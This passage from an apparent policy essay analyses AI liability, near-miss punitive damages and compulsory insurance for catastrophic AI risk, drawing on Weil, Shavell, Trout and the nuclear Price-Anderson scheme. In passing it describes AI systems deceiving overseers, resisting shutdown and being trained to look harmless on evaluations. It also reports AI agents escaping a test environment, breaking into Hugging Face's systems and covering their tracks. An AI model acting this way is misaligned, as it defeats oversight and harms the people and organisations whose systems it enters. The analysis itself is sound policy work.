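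Suppose an AI system is expected to cause $9 million of harm through billing errors and $1 million by deceiving people. Fixing the billing errors wouldn't reduce the risk of catastrophe, so their elasticity is zero, while the elasticity for deception is 1. The average, weighted by the size of the harms, is 0.1. The formula awards no punitive damages for billing errors and puts the whole charge for catastrophe on the deception cases, so the developer can't reduce that charge by fixing its billing software.

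This works well when a system has both trivial and alarming failures, but less well when a developer can fix an alarming failure superficially. In the drug trial, the elasticity is about zero if the precaution is the filter, and perhaps 1 if it is training that makes the system honest. Weil told AXRP that what matters is how far the costly measures a company took to avoid the injury would also reduce the larger risk. A company would choose the filter, so the elasticity would be close to zero. If every small harm had an equally superficial fix, the average elasticity would also be zero, and the formula would require dividing by zero.

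Developers might also settle. Weil proposes sending part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund instead of to the plaintiffs. If the fund took 90 percent, a participant in the drug trial would keep $2 million of her $20 million in punitive damages, plus $100,000 in compensation. She and the developer would both gain from any settlement between $2.1 million and $20.1 million. Unless the fund also took a share of settlements, the developer might pay little more than a tenth of the full $20.1 million.

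### Could a court measure the risk?

To measure an elasticity, experts would have to find out how much a precaution reduces small harms and how much it reduces the risk of catastrophe. They could test its effect on small harms by running the system many times with and without the precaution and counting the deceptions. They couldn't count catastrophes this way, so they would need a substitute, such as how often the system resists being shut down. A developer could have trained the system to do well on that test too.

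The same problem affects *N*, the expected uninsurable harm, which Weil would estimate with evaluations. For each route to catastrophe, one set of evaluations would estimate the probability that the system is capable of following it, and another the probability that a capable system would do so. If these were 10 percent and 2 percent, the system would have a 0.2 percent chance of following that route. Adding up the routes that evaluators identified gives a minimum estimate, since they may have missed some.

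If the developer had trained its model to look harmless on the second set, the 2 percent might fall to 0.2 percent. The punitive damages would then fall from $2 billion to $200 million, though the model would be just as dangerous. This would undermine the main attraction of liability, which is that a developer can't reduce what it owes by getting a better score.

Plaintiffs have an advantage over a regulator because their experts can design new evaluations after the failure, which are harder for the developer to prepare for. Weil thinks the failure should help evaluators choose which routes to examine. But he wants the jury to judge the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it before deployment, so the estimate of *N* shouldn't rise just because the accident happened. He was a little less strict on AXRP, where he said that the way a system failed can reveal what its developer should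 have known.

A court could probably sort failures into rough groups, because a jury can understand why a system that deceives its overseers is more worrying than one that miscalculates a bill. It seems much less likely that anyone could tell a jury whether an elasticity is 0.2 or 0.6, yet the award would be three times as large at 0.6 if the average stayed the same.

Robin Hanson, an economist, has suggested giving juries less discretion. According to the AXRP interview, he would set punitive damages by a fixed formula, and they would rise with the number of items the case matched on a list of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil finds this arbitrary because the formula gives each item equal weight and many of the items aren't simple yes-or-no questions. A fixed list would make awards more predictable, but developers would also know exactly which features to avoid in a lawsuit.

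### Would rough estimates by juries be good enough?

Weil expects each side to bring its own experts. If one expert puts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in a million, the award could be $1 billion or $1 million. He says juries don't have to be accurate, as long as they don't consistently guess too high or too low, because a developer deciding whether to release a model responds to the average award it expects.

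This holds only while the developer can pay. Suppose the right award is $20 billion, and a jury is equally likely to award $2 billion or $38 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer with $20 billion in assets would pay either $2 billion or $20 billion, an average of $11 billion. So even unbiased errors weaken deterrence when awards approach a firm's total assets.

Weil also points out that regulators have to estimate the same risks, and have to do so before any system has failed. Regulation therefore doesn't avoid the problem, but a regulator often needs a less precise estimate. To require the $100 million shutdown system in the earlier example, it only needs to be confident that the system prevents more than $100 million of expected harm. A jury has to name a figure, and any error in that figure distorts the developer's incentive by the same amount.

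Near-miss damages would give developers another reason not to study the dangers of their systems, a problem Ramakrishnan already sees in ordinary liability. Under Weil's rule, an internal study that raised the estimated chance of catastrophe from 0.2 to 0.4 percent could double the award to $4 billion. The rule also covers what a developer should have known, so avoiding the study wouldn't always protect the developer, but plaintiffs would have to show what the study would have found.

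### What the law would have to change

Under existing US law, the plaintiffs in the drug trial probably couldn't get punitive damages. They would have to prove malice or recklessness, which is much worse than ordinary carelessness. Weil told AXRP that the standard requires conduct even "a normal unreasonable person" would have avoided. Strict liability for the injuries wouldn't remove this requirement.

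The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell have attacked this requirement before, arguing that courts should set punitive damages to correct for the lawsuits that injurers escape, regardless of malice. Courts didn't follow them. Weil suspects this is because many lawyers think punitive damages exist to express society's disapproval, so imposing them on someone who did nothing outrageous seems wrong. He tells his listeners not to expect judges to follow his advice either.

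Constitutional limits on the size of awards are another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards far above a single-digit multiple of compensatory damages would be constitutional. The drug-trial award is 200 times the compensation, and the corrected award in the one-in-ten case is 2,000 times. A limit of nine times the compensation would allow $90 million, less than 5 percent of the $2 billion in Weil's calculation.

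The Court has sometimes allowed much higher ratios. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000, and the lead opinion considered how much harm the defendant's scheme could have done if it had succeeded. That supports counting harm that didn't happen, though the defendant had acted in bad faith. *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is less helpful to Weil, because it forbids a jury to punish a defendant for injuring people who aren't part of the lawsuit, and nearly everyone an AI catastrophe might have killed would be outside the lawsuit.

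State legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness. Weil thinks a statute might also ease the constitutional objection, because companies would have fair notice of the penalty. Notice would less clearly resolve the objection about people outside the lawsuit. He admits that legislatures almost always make it harder to sue when they reform tort law. He hopes that growing alarm about AI will change this, and that making companies pay for harm will look moderate to politicians considering a ban.

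Legislatures might also need to change how the law values death. In almost every state, nobody can claim for what a life was worth to the person who lost it, and relatives can sue only for their own losses, such as lost income. If punitive damages stand in for the compensation that a catastrophe's victims could have claimed, the punitive damages for risking a quick and painless extinction would be zero, because no relatives would be left to claim. Weil doubts any court would go that far, but he expects mass deaths to be undervalued unless legislatures correct the rule.

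### Catastrophes without warning

Some catastrophes may not be preceded by a smaller harm of the same kind. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil on AXRP, worried that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replied that many failures fall between those two. A system might defraud people online to build up resources before somebody shut it down, or it might care only about its immediate task and not mind being caught. Even if one system would give no warning, a slightly different one might, and the developer can't be sure which it has built.

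The reply is plausible for the systems he describes, which are either limited or unlucky. It is weaker for a system that is good at judging when it will be caught, and such a system is also more dangerous. Developers who train away each deception they detect may also make the remaining ones harder to detect.

Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability* that his mechanism wouldn't work for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. For those risks, he suggests in his Noema essay that governments may need to consider having a regulator approve each model before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines.

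### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that about 700 agents took part while trying to complete a cybersecurity test and tried to cover their tracks. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had entered outside organisations' systems during tests.

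The Hugging Face break-in closely resembles Weil's drug trial. The agents used forbidden means to complete a task and tried to hide what they had done, but the damage was limited. It is less certain that the incident revealed a risk of catastrophe. *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called it the first cyberattack by autonomous agents, while some security researchers blamed a badly configured test environment.

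A court using Weil's formula would have to settle that dispute. A better-sealed test environment would have prevented the break-in without making the agents less willing to enter other people's systems. If that was the obvious precaution, a developer could argue that the elasticity was low, so the punitive damages should be low too. The plaintiff would answer that secure containment also protects against much worse escapes.

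No court has had to decide, because Hugging Face didn't sue. Delangue asked OpenAI for a full record of what the agents had done and for $100 million in computing power for outside developers to build better defences. As of late July, OpenAI had agreed to neither request, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). A Russian news report, *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), says that by early August Delangue called the talks good and said that a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the wish for a long court battle with a leading AI developer. Press reports up to early October mention no payment.

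On 29 September, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed the first lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face, suing OpenAI in San Francisco. Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face* reports that LASST doesn't claim the agents attacked it. The group says the incident harmed it by forcing it to spend time informing regulators and the public. It wants the court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and to order changes in how the company develops AI. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

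The case involves a California law that could help future plaintiffs. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the law, in force since January 2026, prevents a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. But the orders LASST wants wouldn't make OpenAI pay for the victim's loss, let alone for a catastrophe that didn't happen.

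Near misses of roughly the kind Weil had in mind do occur, and Hugging Face, the victim of the best-known one, preferred to negotiate. This suggests that near-miss lawsuits are unlikely under present law. It is weaker evidence about what would happen under Weil's rule, because Hugging Face had no prospect of winning billions of dollars. Even the $100 million it requested would cover only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, and only if every such risk led to a payment.

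Larger awards would give victims more reason to sue, but would also give developers more reason to keep quiet about incidents. A full record of the agents' actions, which Delangue wanted researchers to study, would become evidence in a claim for billions. Hugging Face could investigate the attack on its own systems, but a victim that hadn't noticed an intrusion would depend on the developer to report it.

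The incident affected OpenAI's behaviour before any court had ordered the company to pay for the break-in. ABC News reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, slowed the pace of development in September, and that the company then delayed releasing its newest model because of security concerns.

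## Can compulsory insurance restore the incentive?

A developer pays near-miss damages only if a smaller accident happens first and somebody sues, but it pays an insurance premium before anything has gone wrong. In return for the premium, a liability insurer pays the damages a court orders against the developer, up to an agreed limit. If the premium equals the damages the insurer expects to pay, a fully covered developer pays for the harm it is expected to cause, whether or not that harm happens.

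Compulsory insurance could solve the problem of developers with too little money to pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a start-up with $1 billion in assets releases the model in the running example, which could cause a $10 billion disaster. Without insurance, the start-up can lose at most $1 billion. Gaming the evaluation therefore has an expected cost of $30 million, which is $10 million for the gaming itself plus $20 million in expected liability (2 percent of $1 billion). Real safety work would cost it $65 million, so the start-up games the evaluation.

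Now suppose the start-up must buy $10 billion of cover from an insurer that can see the true risk. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, the premium is $200 million after gaming and $50 million after real work. The start-up's total cost is $210 million if it games and $110 million if it does the work. A developer with $10 billion of its own would face the same totals.

A premium also helps when the developer is wrong about the risk. In the earlier example, a developer that thought the risk was a fifth of its true size chose to game the metric. If an insurer with a better estimate charges $200 million for cover once the metric has been gamed, the developer has to pay that now, whatever its own estimate.

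### Why the start-up won't buy cover unless it has to

Even after the start-up had done real safety work, full cover would cost it $50 million, while its expected loss from a disaster without insurance is only $5 million. Most of the premium would pay for damages that victims could never have collected from an uninsured start-up.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, illustrates this with a person who owns $10,000 and has a 10 percent chance of causing $50,000 of harm. Without insurance, he expects to lose $1,000. If he buys $1,000 of cover for a fair premium of $100, he still loses his remaining $9,900 in an accident, so his expected cost rises to $1,090. A risk-averse person might buy some cover anyway. Shavell notes that the state could forbid such people to buy insurance, since they might take more care without it.

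Compulsory insurance rules usually require a party's assets and cover together to reach a set amount. Shavell finds that if the insurer can observe how much care the party takes, a party that buys cover to meet this rule behaves as though it owned the required amount. A developer needs more than about $3.33 billion at stake before real work becomes its cheaper option, so the start-up would need roughly $2.35 billion of cover on top of its own assets.

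Shavell also finds that if insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement always does better than the best minimum asset requirement. An asset requirement does not make the parties it admits more careful.

Individuals sometimes can't afford the premium for an activity that is worth doing, such as driving, so it may be best to require less than full cover from them. Firms, however, can often borrow against their future profits to pay the premium. Shavell therefore favours full cover for firms that endanger strangers, provided insurers can observe how much care the firms take. For firms that endanger only their own customers, he thinks a requirement tends to do harm, because customers already take the danger into account when they decide what to buy.

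### What the insurer can see

An insurer that sees only the passing score has to charge both kinds of developer the same premium, so gaming is $50 million cheaper than real work whatever the premium is. An insurer that understands this will expect everyone to game and charge $200 million. A developer that did the real work would then pay $260 million in total, because it couldn't prove it had done the work.

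An insurer that investigates might do better. Suppose it charges $200 million if it detects gaming, which it does with probability *d*, and $50 million otherwise. Including the premium, real work costs $110 million and gaming costs an expected $60 million plus *d* × $150 million, so real work is cheaper once *d* exceeds one third.

| Chance that the insurer detects gaming | Total cost of gaming | Total cost of real work | Cheaper option |
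|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $60m | $110m | Gaming |
| 20% | $90m | $110m | Gaming |
| 33% | $110m | $110m | Equal |
| 50% | $135m | $110m | Real work |
| 100% | $210m | $110m | Real work |

These prices can't last if the insurer detects fewer than a third of gamed scores. If it detects one in five, every developer games its score, and the insurer collects an average of $80 million from each while expecting to pay out $200 million. It would have to charge $200 million even to developers it hasn't caught. Detection would then no longer affect premiums, and gaming would again be $50 million cheaper.

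An insurer has its own money at risk, so it may catch gaming that the regulator has missed. Each gamed score it misses costs it $150 million on average, which is a good reason to hire engineers and demand access to the developer's records. If the law forbids a release without insurance, the insurer can also stop the release by refusing to sell cover, which is a much stronger threat than a higher premium.

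But better inspection can't make up for weak liability, because an insurer charges for the claims it expects to pay rather than for the harm. If victims of the $10 billion disaster would win only one time in five, the fair premium falls to $40 million for a developer that games the metric and $10 million for one that does the real work. Gaming then costs $50 million in total, compared with $70 million for real work, even though the insurer can tell them apart.

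Insurance without liability probably won't make companies bear the costs they impose, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state report about AI policy. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, gives insurers little to price. It limits financial penalties to $1 million, according to Schwarcz and Wolff's *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). An earlier bill, which the governor vetoed, focused on liability for harm.

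### How a mandate can do damage

If the insurer pays for losses the developer would otherwise have paid, insurance weakens the developer's incentive to take care, a problem known as moral hazard. The table compares the start-up with a developer that has $20 billion, assuming each must buy $10 billion of cover.

| | No insurance | Full cover, insurer sees the work | Full cover, insurer sees only the score |
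|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with $1bn | Gaming | Real work | Gaming |
| Developer with $20bn | Real work | Real work | Gaming |

Compulsory insurance improves the start-up's behaviour and leaves the rich developer's unchanged if the insurer can observe how they behave. If the insurer sees only the score, the start-up still games the metric, and the rich developer starts gaming it too because it no longer bears the liability for harm.

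Shavell's version of the rule avoids the worst of this, because a developer with $20 billion could satisfy it without buying insurance. A smaller problem remains for parties too poor to pay in full. They lose everything in an accident with or without a policy, but they have less to lose after paying the premium.

Shavell gives an example in which compulsory insurance removes the incentive to take care. An accident costs $100, and spending $2.49 on care cuts its probability from 15 to 10 percent. A party with $50 takes care, because doing so saves it 5 percent of $50, or $2.50. If a law makes the party buy enough cover to pay nearly all of the harm, the premium leaves it with about $46. Care then saves it only $2.32, which is less than care costs, so the party stops taking it.

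The example depends on a margin of one cent, so it proves that compulsory insurance can make parties less careful, but not that it often will. For a rare catastrophe, the premium is small compared with the developer's assets. A developer with $4 billion might pay about $30 million for $6 billion of cover. It would still lose almost $4 billion in a disaster, so it would still do the real safety work. The serious danger is in making rich developers insure losses they could have paid themselves.

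One remedy is to leave part of the loss with the developer. In the running example, a rich developer keeps doing the real work as long as it would have to pay more than about $3.33 billion itself, even if the insurer sees only the score. The insurer could cover the other $6.67 billion without removing that incentive.

An insurer can also refuse to pay if it discovers after a disaster that the developer had gamed the evaluation. Suppose it charges every developer $50 million and, after a disaster, discovers any gaming with probability *r*. A rich developer whose gaming was discovered would have to pay the $10 billion itself, so gaming costs it $60 million plus *r* × $200 million. Real work is cheaper if *r* exceeds one quarter. The threat doesn't work on the start-up, which would lose at most $1 billion. Gaming costs it no more than $80 million, which is less than real work, and after a refusal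 the victims would get almost nothing.

Even an insurer that sees only the score can stop some releases that shouldn't happen, such as the earlier one that would bring in $80 million. Without insurance, the start-up would game the evaluation and make $50 million after expected damages. If it must first pay a $200 million premium, it won't release the model. But the same premium would also block a release worth $150 million that would be worthwhile even after $110 million of safety work and expected harm. Shavell finds that when insurers can't observe care, compulsory insurance may be better or worse than an asset requirement, depending on whether the gain from better decisions about entering the activity outweighs the loss of care.

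### Drillers, fuel tanks and drivers

The clearest test of compulsory insurance comes from oil and gas wells. In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring drillers to buy private insurance for damage beyond what they could pay themselves. According to the American Economic Association, insurers based premiums on each driller's ability to cover environmental costs and its safety record. Small firms could previously escape large bills through bankruptcy, so if limited assets had been making drillers careless, the law should have changed small firms' behavior the most.

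*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses state records to compare how small and large drillers responded to an insurance requirement. Small firms' environmental performance improved substantially and their production fell. Most of that production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production, whose costs to society may have exceeded its benefits, stopped altogether.

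This is good evidence that a mandate can make firms take more care and improve the mix of firms that operate. But the Texas insurers could consult each driller's past record. An AI developer may have a perfect record until its first catastrophe, so an insurer would learn much less from that record.

Trout reviews evidence from other kinds of pollution and finds that insurance appears to reduce rare, costly accidents such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks. He cites, among other studies, a 2011 paper by Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White on whether private insurers that price by risk reduce environmental accidents. For frequent, minor pollution, he finds that insurance has at best a weak benefit and sometimes makes firms less careful. This pattern is encouraging for catastrophic AI risk, though leaking tanks are a more familiar hazard and easier to inspect.

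Studies of drivers show that insurance's effect on how carefully people drive depends on what the insurer can observe. According to Trout, a 2004 study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful. He also cites research on American drivers who let their insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount. Those drivers were already safer than average, and they became 30 percent safer once they were monitored. A monitoring device records how someone drives, but an AI insurer would need a way to observe safety work that a developer might be trying to fake.

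### Trout's case for a mandate

Trout's framework starts from the observation that insurance can't improve on liability that already works perfectly and could only add moral hazard. Insurance makes an industry safer only if something is already distorting companies' decisions and the insurer corrects more distortion than it adds.

He finds several such distortions among frontier AI developers. Companies race for market share, and the one that moves fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger. A single disaster could turn the public against the whole industry, as the Three Mile Island accident turned it against nuclear power, but each company would rather let its rivals pay to prevent one. Companies may also expect the government to rescue them or pay for the emergency response.

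Safety research has a similar problem, because competitors can copy the results. Suppose a discovery costs $100 million and reduces expected harm by $60 million at each of five developers. No single developer would pay for it, even under full liability. An insurer that covered all five would save $300 million in expected claims, so it would gain by funding the research.

Trout thinks insurers can help most with catastrophes that injure people who don't use the company's product. Even without insurance, a company has a reason to avoid hurting its users, because they may buy from someone else, but other people have no such influence. People in the industry also told him that insurers give disproportionate scrutiny to policies with limits above about $100 million.

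His main precedent is nuclear power. The specialised insurer American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and bases its premiums partly on an engineering rating. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, adds that in the 1970s insurers expected about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government report at the time estimated one per 20,000. For a hundred reactors, the insurers' rate implies an incident every four years, and the government's implies one every two centuries. The insurers' figure turned out to be the right order of magnitude.

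This is Trout's best evidence that an insurer can estimate a catastrophic risk better than the government, even with little data, but it is only one case. Trout also gives insurers part of the credit for the large fall in safety incidents at American plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the operators were working on safety at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the insurers contributed.

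He proposes a mandate with these terms:

- It would apply only to the few developers at the frontier.
- It would cover named catastrophic risks, and the policy could not exclude dangers such as biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure.
- Each developer would need perhaps $2 billion of cover or more.
- The insurer would need a high rating for financial strength.
- Developers could not use a pure captive, which is a subsidiary that insures only its parent company.

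Trout warns against a broader mandate with low limits, such as $100 million, and many permitted exclusions. Insurers would compete for customers, charge too little and wait to learn about the risk from claims. They would also exclude catastrophes, where he thinks insurance could do the most good.

Commercial insurers probably wouldn't sell the policies Trout wants. From his conversations with them, he expects a few to offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover for 6 to 10 percent of the limit, compared with at most 0.5 percent for typical cyber insurance. He expects the market to fail well before cover reaches $2 billion. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If they didn't, the government could set up a joint underwriting association, in which insurance companies have to share the risk.

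A mutual could be good at detecting gaming, because its members understand the technology. If five developers shared a $2 billion claim equally, each would pay $400 million for a disaster at one of them, so each would have a reason to check the others' safety work. Members could also lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear companies have done for their own safety body. But the members would be competitors with secrets to protect, and together they might prefer an easy standard.

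Trout recognises part of this danger. Because courts often judge negligence by industry practice, a single insurer for the whole industry could reduce its payouts by keeping safety practices lax. He thinks strict liability would work better with insurance than negligence would, because it removes this advantage.

The amount of cover can also be too small. In the running example, real work costs an extra $50 million but would reduce the fair premium on a $2 billion policy by only $30 million. A start-up with $1 billion of its own and $2 billion of cover would have $3 billion at stake, less than the $3.33 billion at which the work becomes worth its cost, so the premium alone wouldn't lead it to do the work. The insurer would have to make the work a condition of cover.

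Trout's ban on captives is harder to justify for the richest developers. A company that insures itself through a subsidiary still bears its own losses, and in the simple model that gives a rich company the right incentive. Requiring it to transfer those losses to an outside insurer adds moral hazard. Trout would answer that even rich companies misjudge the danger and race each other, and that a captive is too close to its parent to restrain it. The ban is worth having if an outside insurer reduces risk more by correcting those mistakes than it increases risk by weakening the developer's own incentive. With a $2 billion policy, the incentive should weaken only slightly, since a rich developer would still owe $8 billion after a $10 billion disaster.

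Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, helps insurers price AI risk and could gain from a law that made AI insurance compulsory. But he prefers a mutual insurer owned by the developers, which would less obviously benefit the company, and he argues against the broad mandate that would create the most customers.

### What happened with cyber insurance

Insurance for hacking and data breaches is the closest recent precedent because, as with AI, the technology changes quickly and a customer's precautions are hard to see from outside. This precedent leads Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, to doubt that insurers will price AI cover in a way that rewards companies for becoming safer.

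Part of the problem is how insurers set prices. According to Trout, Schwarcz and Wolff expect premiums to depend on things insurers can easily check, such as the size of a company's operations and the sector that uses its products. Both developers in the running example would then pay the same premium, so gaming would remain $50 million cheaper. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes a similar problem in cyber insurance, where the market took about 20 years to mature and nobody in that time built a way to verify customers' precautions well enough for insurers to reduce risk instead of just pricing it.

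Insurers can also pay out less without reducing harm. After some cyberattacks, they have provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, because a written report could become evidence of negligence. The company then learned less about how to prevent the next attack. An AI insurer could do the same if developers were liable only for negligence. It might even help a developer game its evaluations by encouraging it to collect impressive scores to show a jury.

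Trout accepts much of this but thinks the record has improved. Cyber insurers used to rely on long annual questionnaires, but now they continuously scan customers' systems for weaknesses. They have also agreed to require protections such as multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity besides a password. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits nervous insurers with helping to make this protection standard. Trout adds that laws requiring companies to disclose breaches have made it harder for lawyers to hide them.

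He also argues that crude premiums still do some good, because a company that deploys more systems pays more and so has a reason to deploy fewer. This matches Shavell's result about releases, but such premiums give a developer no reason to choose real safety work over gaming the metrics.

Multi-factor authentication suits insurers because it is easy to check and known to work. Researchers have no equally simple protection against a model that deceives its overseers. Experience with cyber insurance suggests that AI insurers could enforce measures such as basic security around model weights long before they could tell whether a model was safe.

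### Does strict liability make injuries cost too much to insure?

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, raises a different objection, about who ends up paying the premiums. Many legal scholars favour strict liability for AI because AI is so opaque that victims could rarely prove negligence. Geistfeld replies that these scholars ignore the cost of compensating people through liability insurance.

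Many victims already have their own insurance. If an AI product injures someone with health insurance, her health insurer pays for treatment. Under strict liability, the company's liability insurance also covers her injury, and the company raises its prices to pay for that policy, so she pays for two policies that cover the same injury. Geistfeld argues that strict liability would greatly increase this duplication and could leave the public worse off, even if it made AI safer.

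In the running example, real safety work brings society a net gain of $100 million and leaves $50 million of expected harm. Suppose the victims' own insurers would have paid for all of that harm anyway. A 2002 survey that Shavell cites found that American victims received only 42 percent of what defendants paid. At that rate, developers would have to pay about $119 million to deliver $50 million to victims, and the other $69 million would be wasted. Strict liability would still be worthwhile, but not by much, and a smaller gain in safety could reverse the result.

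Geistfeld's argument is strongest for common injuries to a product's users, who have health insurance and pay the higher prices. It is weaker for a catastrophe, because much of the loss would fall on people who had not bought the product, many of whom would not have enough insurance to cover their losses. A mandate limited to catastrophes, like Trout's, would therefore duplicate less existing insurance than strict liability for every AI injury. It would still have to prevent enough harm to justify its premiums.

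### The market in 2026

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their ordinary policies, while others sell policies written specifically for it. In January 2026 Trout described a few specialist insurers and several start-ups, including Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and his own employer. Much of their business comes from young AI companies whose corporate customers want reassurance before buying an unproven product.

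By April, American businesses faced new AI exclusions in ISO's standard policy wording, which many insurers use. Large companies often buy insurance in layers, with one insurer paying claims up to a limit and others paying above it. PropertyCasualty360's *Umbrella and Excess Liability Challenges in the Era of Autonomous Tech* (2026) warns that an exclusion in one layer can leave a gap in a company's overall cover, and that insurers may disagree about whether an exclusion applies to a false answer from an AI system. It suggests that companies with high AI risk consider a captive, which Trout would forbid for frontier developers.

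Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Many existing policies cover AI losses silently, meaning they neither mention nor exclude AI. Abraham and Sharkey expect policies that expressly cover AI to grow as cyber insurance did, which started tiny and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States.

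That is plausible for everyday losses, but ordinary policies typically exclude causes of catastrophe such as warlike acts and the failure of critical infrastructure. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* says the market can't currently insure extreme AI catastrophes. Insurers have no stable record of past losses to set prices from, and one disaster could cost more than any single insurer has. Trout reports that OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't buy enough cover even for multibillion-dollar lawsuits over much smaller harms.

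It is less clear what precautions an AI company must prove it has taken before it can buy a policy. Trout wants insurers to insist on a demanding safety and security standard, and to test live systems themselves by trying to make them misbehave (red-teaming). This costs little compared with testing a nuclear plant. But CSIS finds that insurers can't see which models their customers are running, how they use them, or whether the precautions they claim exist. A published standard would help, but a developer could prepare for an insurer's test just as it prepares for a regulator's. The insurer would have to keep its tests private and change them before each renewal, or its certificate would become another surrogate metric.

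Even an insurer with full information would charge only for losses up to the policy's limit. Trout thinks the largest policy the commercial market could provide is about $20 billion. In the trillion-dollar example, the $2 billion safety measure would lower the fair premium on a policy of that size by only $80 million.

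## Who should bear losses beyond what insurers will cover?

Insurers could pay for only a small part of a very large catastrophe. Trout takes $20 billion as the most they could cover for one company, which is 2 percent of the $1 trillion loss in the earlier example. All American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, and they also need it for hurricanes, fires and car crashes. The practical limit is lower still for a risk as new as AI, and Trout expects the market to fail at not much more than $500 million of cover per developer.

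Without a special arrangement, the developer pays as much of the other $980 billion as it can, and the victims bear the rest. The table lists four alternatives.

| Arrangement | Who pays above the insurance | When they pay |
|---|---|---|
| Industry pool with a cap, as for nuclear power | All operators up to the cap, then perhaps taxpayers | After the accident, over several years |
| Shared residual liability | Rival developers | After the accident, once the responsible developer runs out of money |
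| Catastrophe bonds | Investors | They put up the money in advance |
| Government cover | Taxpayers, with developers paying fees | Fees in advance, compensation afterwards |

All four could get more money to victims, but some leave the developer with much less reason than others to prevent the catastrophe.

### How nuclear power does it

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private companies to build reactors. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes two layers of funds for compensating accident victims.

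The owner of each site pays for the first layer, an insurance policy from American Nuclear Insurers with a lifetime limit of $500 million for the site. It covers injuries, property damage and some environmental clean-up. The required amount was $450 million until the start of 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society. The average site paid about $1.5 million for the policy in 2025, or 0.3 percent of the limit. The insurers Trout spoke to would want 6 to 10 percent for catastrophic AI risks, at least twenty times the nuclear rate.

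The whole industry funds the second layer. If an accident does more than $500 million of damage, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, or roughly $15 billion in total. A 5 percent surcharge can bring the total for both layers to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

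The Act caps the industry's liability at that total. For damages above the cap, it requires Congress only to consider whether to pay more, and it doesn't say where the money would come from. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which recommends a similar structure for AI, describes the government as the third layer, but the Act doesn't guarantee the victims of a very large accident any money from that layer.

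In return for the cap, reactor owners accept liability for all damage to the public and give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. Congress last renewed the scheme in 2024, extending it by 40 years to the end of 2065.

No accident has yet drawn on the second layer. The accident at Three Mile Island produced the largest bill so far, about $71 million. A worse accident could easily exceed the cap. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, and the Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar American accident, with releases from three reactors at one site, would be capped at $47.8 billion.

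The pool weakens an owner's incentive well before damages reach the cap, which critics call an unjustified subsidy. If an accident does $10 billion of damage at a plant with one reactor, the insurer pays the first $500 million and the owners of the 95 reactors split the other $9.5 billion. The plant's owner therefore pays $100 million, which is 1 percent of the damage and no more than it would pay for an accident at someone else's plant. The owner has a much stronger reason to be careful because it would also lose an expensive reactor and have to clean up its own site.

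The other owners have a reason to watch it, because they would pay the remaining $9.4 billion. The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants and shares good safety practice. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recounts that when one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute went to the utility's board and the NRC, and two top executives lost their jobs. He attributes the industry's success in policing itself to peer pressure, fragile public trust and the constant threat of regulation, so it is unclear how much the pooled charge contributes.

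Nuclear power combines surrogate metrics with capped liability. An owner pays no damages above the cap, so beyond that point the public depends on the NRC and on surrogate metrics such as core damage frequency for protection. Even below the cap, courts disagree about whether an owner that met federal safety standards can be liable, and the Supreme Court declined to settle the question in May 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees* (2026).

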